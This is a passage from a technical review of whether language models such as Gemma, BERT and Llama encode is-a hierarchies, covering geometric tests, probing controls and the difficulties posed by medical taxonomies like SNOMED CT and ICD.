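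The nonsense categories and the animal categories with random vectors also formed simplices, the triangles and tetrahedra that Park and colleagues had predicted for sibling categories. Any three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, which almost never happens by chance in 2,048 dimensions. Kiho Park, the original paper's first author, replied that the theory also predicts that each category's words gather at their own corner. In Gemma, the words were slightly scattered.

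Park also found a mistake in the emotion test. Golechha and colleagues expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, and counted it against the method that they looked perpendicular. But their plot did not use an estimated vector for joy. When Park estimated one from their word list, its cosine with sadness was 0.22, so the two vectors are mildly similar, as the theory predicts for siblings that share a parent. Park reported a cosine of 0.68 between sadness and sadness minus joy, but this is less informative, because two perpendicular vectors of equal length would give 0.71.

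This reply doesn't affect the results for nonsense categories or random vectors. Park agreed that the first version of the paper didn't have enough baselines, and the group added several.

### Why made-up categories produce right angles

One reason is that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular. The cosine between them averages zero and is typically about 1/√n in size, where n is the number of dimensions. Gemma-2B has 2,048 dimensions, so the typical size is about 0.022, or about 1.3 degrees from a right angle.

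The other reason is whitening, which equalizes the variance in all directions. This makes the typical dot product between two words 1/√n times their average squared length, however the model arranged them. Most pairs are therefore almost perpendicular, although some, such as "dog" and "puppy", can still be much more similar.

Golechha and colleagues also criticize the definition of the causal inner product. The definition requires concepts that can vary independently to be perpendicular, but it allows other concepts to be perpendicular too. An inner product that made every pair of concepts perpendicular would therefore satisfy it.

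They illustrate the problem with a vocabulary of six letters, a to f, in six dimensions. Because there are as many dimensions as words, whitening can make all the word vectors perpendicular, so we can write a = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and so on. They then sort the letters into meaningless categories, calling a, b and c "bleggs" and the other letters "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip".

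Park and colleagues require a category's vector to have the same dot product with each member as with itself. Here that makes it the average of its members:

blegg = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0), lant = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

The step from parent to child is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0), so

blegg · (lant − blegg) = 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0.

Golechha and colleagues add the members instead of averaging them, which gives −2 instead of 0, but their point holds once the vectors have the right length. The contrast between siblings is also perpendicular to the parent, since blegg · (lant − nant) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. Any other way of sorting the letters into nested categories would give the same right angles, so we can't use the angles to determine which categories are real.

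Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all its word vectors exactly perpendicular. Golechha and colleagues argue that made-up hierarchies should still satisfy the theorem approximately, with errors of around 1/√n.

### Random parents and shuffled words

The published version of Park and colleagues' paper includes a control that replaces the real parent with a randomly chosen concept. The cosine then moved far from zero, which they took as a sign that the right angles were not merely due to high dimensionality.

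Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, consider this contrast largely trivial. If a child vector c is perpendicular to an unrelated vector p, then

p · (c − p) = 0 − |p|² = −|p|²,

which can't be zero. The six-letter example shows the same effect. The letter d is not a blegg, and the cosine between "blegg" and d minus "blegg" is −0.5, although none of the categories mean anything. A random parent therefore fails the test even in a space without meaning, so this control can't distinguish real hierarchies from invented ones. It does show that high dimensionality alone doesn't explain the right angles. The child's words also have to be among the parent's.

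A better control shuffles the vectors among the words and leaves the word lists unchanged. This amounts to using nonsense categories that are still nested. In Park's example, the child category might contain "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its parent might contain those three plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". With complete word lists, the shuffled vectors gave cosines near zero, as the unshuffled ones did.

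Park and colleagues explain this in an appendix. Suppose that all word vectors are perpendicular and have squared length L. The parent has N words, the child has n of them, and each category's vector is the average of its words. Each of the child's words has a dot product of L with itself in the parent's list and zero with every other word, so

child · parent = nL / (nN) = L/N,

parent · parent = NL / N² = L/N.

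The parent vector's dot product with the child vector equals its dot product with itself, so its dot product with the step from parent to child is zero. Nesting one word list inside the other is enough to produce this right angle.

To break this nesting, Park and colleagues estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words, chosen independently for each concept. The sample for "mammal" then includes some words missing from the sample for "animal".

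| Cosine between parent and child minus parent | Complete word lists | Independent 70% samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's vectors | near 0 | near 0 |
| Shuffled vectors | near 0 | about −0.2 |
| Random parent | far from 0 | far from 0 |

The difference between the real and shuffled vectors is the best answer to the objection from Golechha and colleagues. Both sets have 2,048 dimensions and the same whitening, so neither property can explain the difference. A cosine of −0.2 is also about nine times larger in magnitude than is typical for two random directions. Park and colleagues report similar results for successive steps down the hierarchy, for verbs and for Llama-3-8B.

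### What the 70% test measures

We can work out roughly where the −0.2 comes from. Each word in the child's sample has a 70% chance of also being in the parent's sample. With perpendicular word vectors, the dot product between child and parent therefore falls to 0.7 L/N, where N is now the size of the parent's sample, while the parent's squared length is still L/N. If the parent's list is r times as long as the child's, the cosine is

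−0.3 / √(r − 0.4).

For a parent with three times as many words as the child, this gives −0.19. The calculation uses simple averages, which Park and colleagues say are similar to the vectors from their estimator.

Gemma's real vectors avoid this drop because a mammal word missing from the animal sample still resembles the animal words in it. Animal words therefore share something in Gemma's vocabulary beyond being on the same list. This result reflects meaning, but mainly the meaning of "animal" rather than "mammal". An arbitrary third of the animal words, such as those early in the alphabet, would also share this common animal component. If we used that group as the child, the step from "animal" to it should therefore also be nearly perpendicular to "animal". Shuffling all the vectors doesn't test this possibility, but a control with a real parent and an arbitrary child would.

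A real child category could fail this test even when an arbitrary group passes it. For example, if Gemma's vectors made fish less animal-like than mammals, the cosine for fish would be negative. The near-zero cosines therefore also suggest that, as the theory requires, the animal direction doesn't strongly favour one branch of animals over another.

The similarity between siblings is simpler to interpret. Mammal and bird lists share almost no words, so nesting can't make their vectors similar. After shuffling, parents and children still resembled each other because they shared words, but siblings became nearly perpendicular. Siblings were clearly similar with Gemma's real vectors, so their similarity must come from how Gemma arranges words. However, it shows only that Gemma represents mammals and birds as related, not that it places either under "animal".

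Nested lists could also affect a newer result that seems to extend the geometry beyond the final layer. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied 44 vision and language models and reported that the right angle holds at every layer. They also found that the steps from a parent to two of its children had an average cosine of about −0.30.

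They represent each concept by the average of its members. If a parent's members are exactly those of all its children, then the steps from the parent to each child, weighted by the child's number of members, add up to zero for any set of vectors. The average dot product between the parent and these steps, with the same weights, is therefore also zero. For four children of equal size and steps of equal length, the average cosine between different steps would be −0.33, close to the figure they found. To show that the models learned this pattern, researchers would have to break the nesting of the children's members within the parent's, as Park and colleagues did.

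Shang and colleagues' comparison between models is more informative. They rotated one language model's vectors to line up with those of another. They then compared the steps between concepts in the two models, such as the step from "cat" to "dog". The average cosine between matching steps was 0.91 for pairs of language models and 0.49 for a vision model paired with a language model. Networks with random weights showed almost no agreement. The models therefore learned similar relations between concepts, but the measure covers pairs of concepts in general, not only is-a links.

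### The same right angles from word co-occurrence

The 70% test shows that the geometry depends on meaning, but vectors built from word statistics can also pass it. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart applied the test to word vectors that didn't come from a language model. They built these vectors, with up to 2,048 dimensions, from their fitted formula for how average co-occurrence falls with distance in WordNet. They then estimated concept vectors by Park and colleagues' method, using independent 70% samples.

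The cosines between parents and child-minus-parent steps were again close to zero. Words held out of the samples also had larger projections onto their own category's vector than random words did. This test requires held-out words to resemble the sampled ones, and they do because the formula makes words on the same branch similar. For example, a mammal word missing from the animal sample still resembles the animal words. The angles between successive steps down the hierarchy were again close to 90 degrees, and shuffling the vectors moved them further away from 90.

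This is a strong argument against treating the right angle as evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchies, but it doesn't yet show that ordinary text would give the same result. The formula sets the similarity of two words entirely by their distance in WordNet, so Nava and Wyart built the hierarchy into the vectors. Real word counts vary widely around the average. Applying the 70% test to vectors built directly from the Wikipedia counts would show whether the right angles still appear despite that variation.

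The cosines and projections also varied more in the co-occurrence model than in Gemma. Gemma's more regular geometry could come from its much larger training text, or from information missing from word-pair counts.

In Park and colleagues' theory, the angle is exactly 90 degrees in the ideal case, and any departure from it is noise. Nava and Wyart's model predicts small departures even without noise. Researchers could calculate the predicted departure for each parent-child pair and compare it with the one measured in Gemma. A close match across many pairs would favour the co-occurrence explanation much more clearly than another average near zero.

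### Which findings need more than word statistics

The table separates findings that can arise without meaning from those that require only word statistics. "Expected" marks results that follow from the mathematics but that Nava and Wyart did not report testing directly.

| Finding in Gemma's vocabulary vectors | With random or shuffled vectors | With co-occurrence vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling categories form a simplex | yes | expected |
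| Right angles with complete word lists | yes | expected |
| Right angles with independent 70% samples | no | yes |
| Held-out words fit their category | no | yes |
| Sibling categories resemble each other | no | expected |

The first two findings therefore can't support any of the three views. The other three findings show that Gemma's vectors reflect what words mean, but they don't establish whether Gemma has anything more than word statistics. The same is true of the shifts in odds that Park and colleagues calculated from these vectors, since co-occurrence vectors with similar geometry would produce similar shifts.

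How often words appear together may also limit where such geometry appears. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study of two open models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, by Merullo and colleagues. Merullo and colleagues found linear representations for relations whose terms often appear together, such as a country and its capital, but not for rarer combinations, such as a company and its chief executive. Lee and colleagues argue more generally that a claim about linear representation can be tested only when the model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature are stated. Finding this geometry for common nouns therefore doesn't show that it exists for rarer terms.

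Researchers have to study a model while it processes text to show that it does more than store word statistics. The edits in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* meet this requirement, but a model may need only one stored link to name a concept's parent.

A harder test would check whether an edit also changes what the model infers. Suppose a prompt introduces an invented disease as a kind of pneumonia, and researchers edit the model's hidden state so that it treats the disease as a kind of fracture. They could then ask about a property that all fractures share but that people rarely mention with the word "fracture". The edit might change an answer about a commonly mentioned property, such as pain, through association alone. A correct change for a rarely mentioned property would be much better evidence that the model uses the category to reason.

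## Whether probes detect direction and level or only relatedness

Researchers can also use a probe to look for is-a links in a model's hidden states. They train it on the model's vectors for pairs of words from WordNet, with each pair labelled by whether the second word is a broader term for the first. A probe can often score high on new pairs without comparing the two words, so a high score does not by itself show that the vectors encode the hierarchy.

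### How a probe can ignore one of the words

Suppose the training data consist of four pairs.

| First word | Second word | Is the second a broader term for the first? |
|---|---|---|
| dog | animal | yes |
| cat | animal | yes |
| dog | piano | no |
| cat | table | no |

A classifier that answers yes whenever the second word is "animal" will wrongly accept the pair (oak, animal). It can still score well in testing if the true test pairs contain the same few categories and the false ones contain random words. Levy and colleagues called this problem lexical memorization in 2015. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) warns that a classifier trained on such pairs may accept anything paired with "animal". In *HyperLex* (2016), a study of how strongly one concept counts as a type of another, trained models gave high scores even to (plant,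 animal).

For the simplest probes, no training data could solve the problem. A common method is to join the two word vectors, x and y, end to end. A linear probe then computes

s(x, y) = a · x + b · y + c,

where a, b and c come from training, and answers yes if the score is above zero. Each word adds a fixed amount to the score, whatever the other word is. It follows that

s(dog, animal) + s(oak, plant) = s(dog, plant) + s(oak, animal).

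Both scores on the left should be positive because those pairs are true, and neither score on the right should be because those pairs are false. No choice of a, b and c can achieve this, because the two sums are equal. The same is true of a linear probe trained on the difference between the vectors. Such a probe can learn which words tend to be narrow and which tend to be broad, but not which narrow word belongs under which broad one. A probe that has a hidden layer or multiplies the two vectors together can learn this in principle, but it may still learn only which words tend to be narrow or broad.

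### Testing on new words

One remedy is to keep every word in the training pairs out of the test pairs. Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2023), in *Fine-tuning language models to recognize semantic relations*, measured how much difference this makes. They fine-tuned BERT and T5, adjusting the whole model instead of training a probe on fixed vectors. Their data covered is-a links and, in most cases, other relations such as part-of. Separating the words left only about a third of the training pairs, so they also trained the models on equally small sets without the separation. The table gives BERT's F1 scores and estimated human scores based on 100 pairs.

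| Dataset | Words shared | No words shared | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| K&H+N | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| BLESS | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| ROOT09 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| EVALution | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.82 |

On K&H+N, BERT lost 20 points when it could no longer rely on familiar words. It lost only one to three points on the other datasets, though T5 lost 12 on BLESS. The size of the drop therefore depends on the data, and we can learn little from a high score on shared words until the model has also been tested without them.

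The drop was larger for a probe with one hidden layer that Ravichander and colleagues trained on BERT's fixed vectors. According to Cao and colleagues, its accuracy was above 90% when it had seen one of the two words in training, but below 60%, close to chance, when it had seen neither. Ravichander and colleagues concluded that BERT does not represent hypernymy consistently. However, they tested only 576 pairs, so the probe may have had too few examples to learn a general rule.

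Testing on new words doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016) suggests that classifiers may learn which regions of the vector space contain typical broader terms. A probe trained without "animal" could still classify it as a category because its vector lies near those for "plant" and "organism". The probe would then still accept (oak, animal) because of where "animal" lies, regardless of its relation to "oak".

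Roussinov and colleagues found a similar weakness in a model they had trained and tested on separate words. They made up 100 names by adding "air" to ordinary words, such as "car air" and "circle air", and the model classified all of them as airlines. It also classified all 30 real airlines they tried as airports and 62% of them as record labels. Most false pairs in its training data were unrelated, such as "oregon" and "piano", so it could do well by checking that the first term looked like a name and that the topics matched.

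*Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read* (2015) tested classifiers on the differences between word vectors, with no words shared between training and testing. As the researchers added random word pairs to the test, a growing share of the pairs the classifiers accepted were false. Training on random pairs as well reduced these errors, but the classifiers then missed many more true pairs.

### Random labels as a control

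Another approach is to measure how much a probe can memorize. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did this for part-of-speech tagging, where a probe has to decide whether each word is a noun, a verb and so on. They used vectors from ELMo, a language model from 2018. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it in every sentence. "Dog" might always count as a preposition, for example. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing them word by word. They define

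selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. A linear probe scored almost the same on the real task (97.2%) but only 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26 points. The linear probe's result is better evidence about ELMo because that probe was less able to memorize arbitrary tags. Barez and colleagues still describe selectivity as a check on whether a high score comes from the model's vectors or the probe's own capacity.

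Control tasks overlap with the previous remedy. Nobody can predict a random tag for a new word, so if all the test words are new, the control score falls to chance. Selectivity is then accuracy minus chance, which doesn't show whether a probe has learned which regions contain broad terms. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) similarly argues that the best strategy on a control task is to memorize the known words and guess the most frequent tag for the rest, which makes the task trivial and unlike natural language.

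A more useful control would preserve the shortcut and remove everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control in a study of models' written reasoning. Its probes predict whether inserting a hidden state into the model will lead to success, which happens more often with states from early in the reasoning. The researchers shuffled the correct labels among states from the same position, so that a control probe could learn only the effect of position. The real probes still predicted success better than the control probe did.

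For is-a links, researchers could shuffle the yes and no labels among all the pairs that end in "animal". A control probe trained on the shuffled labels could still learn how often "animal" is the right answer, but not for which words. Any advantage of the real probe over this control would have to come from the first word or from the relation between the two words.

### Choosing harder false pairs

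Different false pairs test for different shortcuts. A probe might accept the true pair (dog, mammal) only because "mammal" is a broad term, or only because the two words are related.

| False pair | Example | Rejected by "second word is broad"? | Rejected by "words are related"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | dog, piano | yes | yes |
| Reversed | mammal, dog | yes | no |
| Sibling | dog, cat | yes | no |
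| Distant category | dog, vehicle | no | yes |
| Nearby category | dog, reptile | no | no |

Random pairs are the easiest negative examples to collect and the least informative. Sibling pairs, such as "dog" and "cat", are much better at exposing a probe that detects only relatedness, but a probe can reject them just because "cat" is not a broad term. Roussinov and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the ROOT09 data, which include siblings, and it reached an F1 score of 0.98 on is-a pairs. This shows that BERT could distinguish parents from siblings, but not that it could match each child to its parent.

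A probe that combined the two rules would reject every false pair in the table except (dog, reptile). To reject that pair, it would also need information about which branch "dog" is on. Similarity can provide this for typical animals, since "dog" is probably closer to "mammal" than to "reptile". Atypical animals are a harder test. A whale, for example, is a mammal but resembles a fish in many ways.

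### Reading depth and distance from BERT

Some probes estimate a word's position in the hierarchy instead of classifying pairs. In *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020), Limisiewicz and Mareček trained linear probes on BERT's vectors to estimate a word's depth in WordNet (the number of links between it and the top) and the distance between two words. Each probe rotates the vectors and then stretches or shrinks them along each axis. According to Cao and colleagues' summary, about twenty dimensions were enough to predict both depth and distance accurately.

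On its own, distance can't show which word is broader, but together with depth it can. In a tree, y is a broader term for x exactly when

distance(x, y) = depth(x) − depth(y), with depth(x) greater than depth(y).

In the seven-word organism tree from an earlier section, "bird" (depth 2) and "animal" (depth 1) are one link apart, so the equation holds. It fails for "bird" and "fish", which are two links apart but have the same depth, and for "bird" and "plant", which are three links apart but differ in depth by one. A probe that got both distance and depth exactly right would therefore recover every is-a link in the tree, but an error of one step would be enough to give a wrong answer.

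The result is less conclusive than it looks. Depth is a property of a single word, so a probe can memorize it for common nouns that appear in both the training and test sentences. Limisiewicz and Mareček trained the same probes on random trees to measure this memorization. Cao and colleagues also point out that the distances covered only words in the same sentence, where the surrounding text might help.

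For their main test, Lovón-Melgarejo and colleagues gave each model a concept's name and definition, averaged the resulting vectors, and checked whether the distances between concepts satisfied their six inequalities. They did not train a classifier for this test. The table shows how often a concept was closer to its parent than to three other relatives. Random distances would give about 50%.

| Parent closer than | fastText | BERT | RoBERTa-large | CTP | S-MPNet |
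|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ancestor | 79.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 59.9% | 85.6% |
| sibling | 49.9% | 37.9% | 37.2% | 22.4% | 70.0% |
| far relative | 81.6% | 71.8% | 71.1% | 36.2% | 88.3% |

BERT put the sibling closer than the parent in 62% of cases. Only models trained on sentence similarity, such as S-MPNet, usually put the parent closer. FastText, which gives each word the same vector regardless of context, did better than BERT on all three comparisons.

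These distances don't fit either geometric view well. In the worked examples for both views, "bird" is more similar to its parent "animal" than to its siblings. But both views mainly describe vocabulary vectors, while this test used definitions, which may have made siblings more similar because dictionaries describe similar things in similar words.

CTP is a version of RoBERTa-large that other researchers had trained to predict hypernyms. That training made its distances less like those in a hierarchy, and it averaged 37.7% over all six inequalities, below the random baseline. A model can therefore learn to classify is-a pairs without arranging its concepts by their distance in the taxonomy. CTP may still encode the hierarchy in a few directions that have little effect on overall distance.

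### Reversing the pair

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp tested direction by swapping the two words in each pair. They used two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2, and the much larger Llama 3.1 8B. They drew 1,000 word pairs from WordNet for each of four relations (hypernymy, hyponymy, synonymy and antonymy) and added 1,000 random pairs. The training and test pairs shared no words.

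They put each pair into three neutral sentences, such as "The word A relates to B", and averaged the hidden states over each sentence. A linear probe at each layer then chose among the five labels. Averaging two fixed word vectors would give the same result in either order, so the probe can detect direction only because the hidden states depend on word order. In these models, the hidden state at the second word can contain information about the first, but not the reverse.

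At its best layer, the probe on Llama correctly labelled 75% of the hypernymy pairs and 84% of the hyponymy pairs. Guessing among five equally common labels would give 20%. Antonyms were easiest, at 98%, and synonyms hardest, at 74%.

For the reversal test, Diera and Scherp used only the hypernymy, hyponymy and random pairs. The table gives the accuracy before and after they swapped the words.

| Original label | Order | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
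|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | original | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Hypernymy | reversed | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Hyponymy | original | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Hyponymy | reversed | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Random | original | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Random | reversed | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Swapping the two words also swaps the correct label, from hypernymy to hyponymy or vice versa. The 0.65 for Llama therefore means that the probe correctly classified 65% of the reversed hyponymy pairs as hypernymy. We can't tell whether the probe was less accurate when the broader word came first or second, because the paper is inconsistent about which order counts as hypernymy. Its overview of the data gives "dog → animal" as hypernymy, while its description of the reversal test gives "The word animal relates to dog".

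Diera and Scherp don't give a chance level for this test. It would be 0.20 if the probe still had five possible labels and 0.33 if it had three. The scores are higher than in the main experiment, which suggests three. A more useful comparison is with a probe that detects hierarchical pairs but not their order. It would give both versions of a pair the same label, which could be correct for only one of them, so its accuracies on the two versions could add up to no more than 1.

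For Llama, the two scores add up to 1.69 for the hypernymy pairs and 1.54 for the hyponymy pairs. If both scores come from the same layer, the probe must have labelled at least 69% and 54% of these pairs correctly in both orders. For Pythia, the same calculation gives minimums of only 29% and 10%. The Llama result is good evidence that a probe can read direction from that model's hidden states when the model processes both words together.

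Diera and Scherp conclude that models encode hypernymy more robustly than hyponymy, but the larger drop for hyponymy might also come from the data. A reversed hyponymy pair is a hypernymy pair, so if the two sets contained the same kinds of words, the probe should have recognized the reversed pairs about as often as the original hypernymy pairs (0.88), but the rate was 0.65. The sets could differ because of how the researchers drew them. For example, picking a word and then one of its narrower terms favours different words from picking a word and then its broader term. The probe might have learned some of these differences as well as the direction.

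The test also leaves out siblings and wrong categories. A probe could pass by detecting that the two words are related and that one is more general than the other. Such a probe would detect direction but might still accept (dog, reptile).

### Interventions that change only the probe's answer

Diera and Scherp also used sparse autoencoders to find which features the probe relied on. They trained a probe on the autoencoder's features and selected those with the largest weights for each relation. For Llama, they used 256 of the 32,768 features. They then added a relation's features to random pairs, or removed them from pairs that had that relation.

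In Llama, adding the hypernymy features raised the share of random pairs that the probe labelled as hypernymy by 69 percentage points, and the equivalent increase for hyponymy was 75 points. Removing the features changed a correct answer in 35% of all hypernymy pairs and 41% of all hyponymy pairs. Removal also reduced the probe's preference for the right label much more for hyponymy than for hypernymy. The researchers infer that hypernymy is spread over many features while hyponymy depends on fewer. In GPT-2, adding features changed at most 9% of the answers.

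These changes are not very surprising, because a linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the features, so changing the features with the largest weights is bound to affect it strongly. For the same reason, we would expect randomly chosen features to have a smaller effect, and they had less than a tenth of the effect. The experiment shows how the probe's evidence is distributed among the features. It doesn't show that Llama uses those features, because the researchers did not measure the effect on the model's own output, and they make no claim about it.

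The probe also depended on the wording of the sentences. With a new sentence, "A occurs with B", its average accuracy across Llama's layers and all the relations fell from 0.72 to 0.47. The best layer still did well, so some of the information remained despite the new wording.

### Comparing words from separate sentences

Each sentence in the previous study contained both words, so the model could compute their relation while processing the sentence. Cao and colleagues asked whether the relation can already be read from vectors that the model computes separately for each word. They took nouns from texts in which people had labeled every noun with its WordNet sense, and excluded pairs from the same sentence. If the relation is readable, the hidden states for "gym" in one sentence and "building" in another should show that a gym is a kind of building.

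Their probe multiplies the two vectors. For each relation r, it computes

s_r(x, y) = xᵀ W_r y,

where W_r is a matrix learned for that relation, and chooses the relation with the highest score. This avoids the limitation of the simple linear probe, because the effect of one word depends on the other. The seven possible labels were hypernymy, hyponymy, two part-whole relations, synonymy, antonymy and no relation. The training and test pairs shared no words, and the researchers trained the probe only on direct links.

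As a control, they trained the same probe on random vectors and subtracted its score from the original probe's score. The table shows the results for the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The scores for random vectors are the difference between the other two columns.

| Measure | Llama's vectors | Random vectors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy, F1 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Hyponymy, F1 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
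| Hypernymy, correct in both orders | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Hyponymy, correct in both orders | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Hypernymy, indirect links, F1 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Hyponymy, indirect links, F1 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.12 |

Llama did better on all these measures than the other two language models, ModernBERT (a newer relative of BERT) and LLaDA (which generates text by filling in masked words over several steps). FastText beat random vectors by only 0.12 for hypernymy and 0.06 for getting hypernymy right in both orders.

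The probe labelled only a quarter of Llama's is-a pairs correctly in both orders, compared with 54% or more in Diera and Scherp's test. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the data, number of labels, layers and probes all differ. But we would expect such a gap if a model works out much of the relation only when it processes the two words together. The relation would then not be fully visible in the words' separate positions, although a purely geometric view of hierarchy implies that it is.

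The probe itself may also have lowered the scores. Swapping the two words changes the score from xᵀ W_r y to yᵀ W_r x, which equals xᵀ W_rᵀ y. To handle both orders reliably, the probe would need a hyponymy matrix that is roughly the transpose of its hypernymy matrix. Training doesn't enforce this, and the researchers removed reversed pairs from the data. Each matrix for Llama has almost 17 million entries, while the hypernymy data contain only 3,571 pairs of word senses, although each pair occurs in many sentences. A probe with fewer parameters might have detected more structure.

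The advantage over random vectors also shrank as the chain between two words grew longer. It stayed above 0.10 for chains of two to six links and fell below zero at nine. For example, the probe might recognize a gym as a building but not as an object. Distant links may have a different geometry from direct ones. Cao and colleagues suggest that the contexts of distant terms have too little in common, since sentences about gyms rarely resemble sentences about objects in general.

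They also tested where the directional information comes from. For Llama, hiding the word itself cut the score for hypernymy in both orders by 0.17 on average, while removing the correct context cut it by 0.02. Direction therefore depends mostly on the identity of the words. This could be because each word's vector indicates how general the word is, or because it contains more specific information about the word's place in the taxonomy.

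### What a probe has to pass

To show that a hierarchy is readable from a model's vectors, a probe should:

- work on pairs in which both words are new to it
- do clearly better than the same probe trained on random vectors, or on labels shuffled among pairs with the same broader term
- give the right label for both orders of a pair
- reject siblings (dog, cat) and nearby categories (dog, reptile), and correctly place atypical members such as whales
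- recognize indirect links after training only on direct ones.

Cao and colleagues ran every test on this list except the fourth, and their results were positive but modest. Diera and Scherp have stronger evidence of direction, but they didn't test siblings, nearby categories or longer chains separately. Linear Hierarchical Encoding comes closer to the fourth test because it makes the probe choose among several possible parents, but it doesn't require the links in a chain to agree with each other.

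## Whether the findings hold for medical categories

Most studies of hierarchy inside language models use animals, places or household objects. Models correctly answer many questions about kinds of disease, but few researchers have looked for a medical hierarchy inside them. Most of that work covers broad groups, such as respiratory or circulatory disease.

### What makes medicine a harder test

The medical terminology SNOMED CT had 364,901 active concepts in its May 2023 international edition, about 117,000 of them clinical findings, according to *SNOMED CT entity linking challenge*. Many concepts have names of several words that rarely appear in ordinary text, which is a problem for all three views. Park and colleagues' method needs categories whose members are single tokens. The word-statistics theory needs terms that appear together often enough to be counted. If models recall separate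 facts, they can recall only links that people wrote down often enough for the models to learn.

SNOMED CT gives each concept a number that several names can share. *Semantic Relations* uses the example of concept 22298006, myocardial infarction, which has the synonyms "heart attack" and "MI". Is-a links arrange the concepts into 19 hierarchies, including clinical findings, procedures and body structures.

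A concept can have more than one parent. *Hierarchical Retrieval with Out-Of-Vocabulary Queries* (2025) describes diabetes mellitus as both a disorder of glucose metabolism and a disorder of the endocrine system. SNOMED CT defines a disorder of the endocrine system as any disease located in an endocrine structure, so a program can infer which diseases belong under it. *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* distinguishes these inferred links from stated links, which the terminology's editors enter directly. Inferred links are useful for testing language models because some of them may never have appeared in a textbook.

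Several parents are not a problem for the linear-structure view in principle. Suppose that

disease = (1, 0, 0), glucose disorder = (1, 2, 0), endocrine disorder = (1, 0, 2), diabetes mellitus = (1, 2, 2).

The step to "diabetes mellitus" is (0, 0, 2) from "glucose disorder" and (0, 2, 0) from "endocrine disorder". Each step is perpendicular to the vector of the parent it starts from, so the vector for diabetes mellitus contains both parents. The word-statistics theory would need more work to cover concepts with two parents, because Nava and Wyart's proofs apply only to trees, in which every concept has one parent.

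The International *Statistical* Classification of Diseases and Related Health Problems (ICD) is instead designed for counting cases. Each code has exactly one parent, so a health service can add up the cases in every chapter without counting any diagnosis twice. *ICU-TSB* (2025) describes this structure for ICD-9-CM, an older American version. But which parent a code has is partly a matter of convention. ICD-10 puts viral pneumonia in the respiratory chapter, although it is also an infection. A test that used the ICD as its answer key would therefore mark "viral pneumonia is an infectious disease" as false.

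Kawasaki disease, a vasculitis (an inflammation of blood vessels) that mainly affects young children, is another example. ICD-9 placed it among circulatory diseases, while ICD-10 places it among diseases of the musculoskeletal system and connective tissue, although it is a vasculitis under both versions.

Even with SNOMED CT, a test that accepts only one answer can mark valid answers wrong. *A framework for structuring Thai medical documents*, which used language models to link clinical text to SNOMED CT, gives the example of a stroke scale that appears in two of the terminology's hierarchies. The answer key listed only one of the two concepts, so a model that chose the other was marked wrong, although its answer was clinically valid.

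### When the name contains the answer

The name "viral pneumonia" contains the word "pneumonia", so a person or a language model can tell that one is a type of the other without any medical knowledge. Medical names are often built this way, so a model could score well on a test of disease categories by matching words.

Sun, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models a Good Replacement of Taxonomies?*, found signs of this in a benchmark called TaxoGlimpse. Models usually did worse on more specific entries, but in a taxonomy of living things, most models suddenly improved at the last step, from species to genus. A species name includes the name of its genus, as in *Verbascum chaixii*, which belongs to *Verbascum*. Accuracy also rose towards the specific end of a taxonomy of adverse medical events, where narrower and broader terms have similar names.

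The same problem affects probes. Researchers often use the hidden state at the last token of a name to represent the whole concept. For "viral pneumonia", that token is "pneumonia" or its last fragment, so a probe that identifies the parent category from this hidden state may only be detecting the word "pneumonia".

Shared words in disease names can also be misleading. Diabetes insipidus and diabetes mellitus both cause thirst and frequent urination, but diabetes insipidus is a disorder of water balance, not blood sugar. German measles (rubella) and measles are caused by different viruses.

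### A small test set

A test can distinguish knowledge of diseases from word matching if it includes four kinds of statement. The correct answers below follow ordinary medical usage.

| Kind of statement | Examples | Correct answer | Answer from word matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, shared words | Viral pneumonia is a kind of pneumonia. Type 1 diabetes mellitus is a kind of diabetes mellitus. | yes | yes |
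| True, no shared words | Kawasaki disease is a kind of vasculitis. Rubella is a kind of viral infection. | yes | no |
| False, shared words | German measles is a kind of measles. Diabetes insipidus is a kind of diabetes mellitus. | no | yes |
| Reversed | Every pneumonia is a viral pneumonia. Every vasculitis is Kawasaki disease. | no | yes for pneumonia, no for vasculitis |

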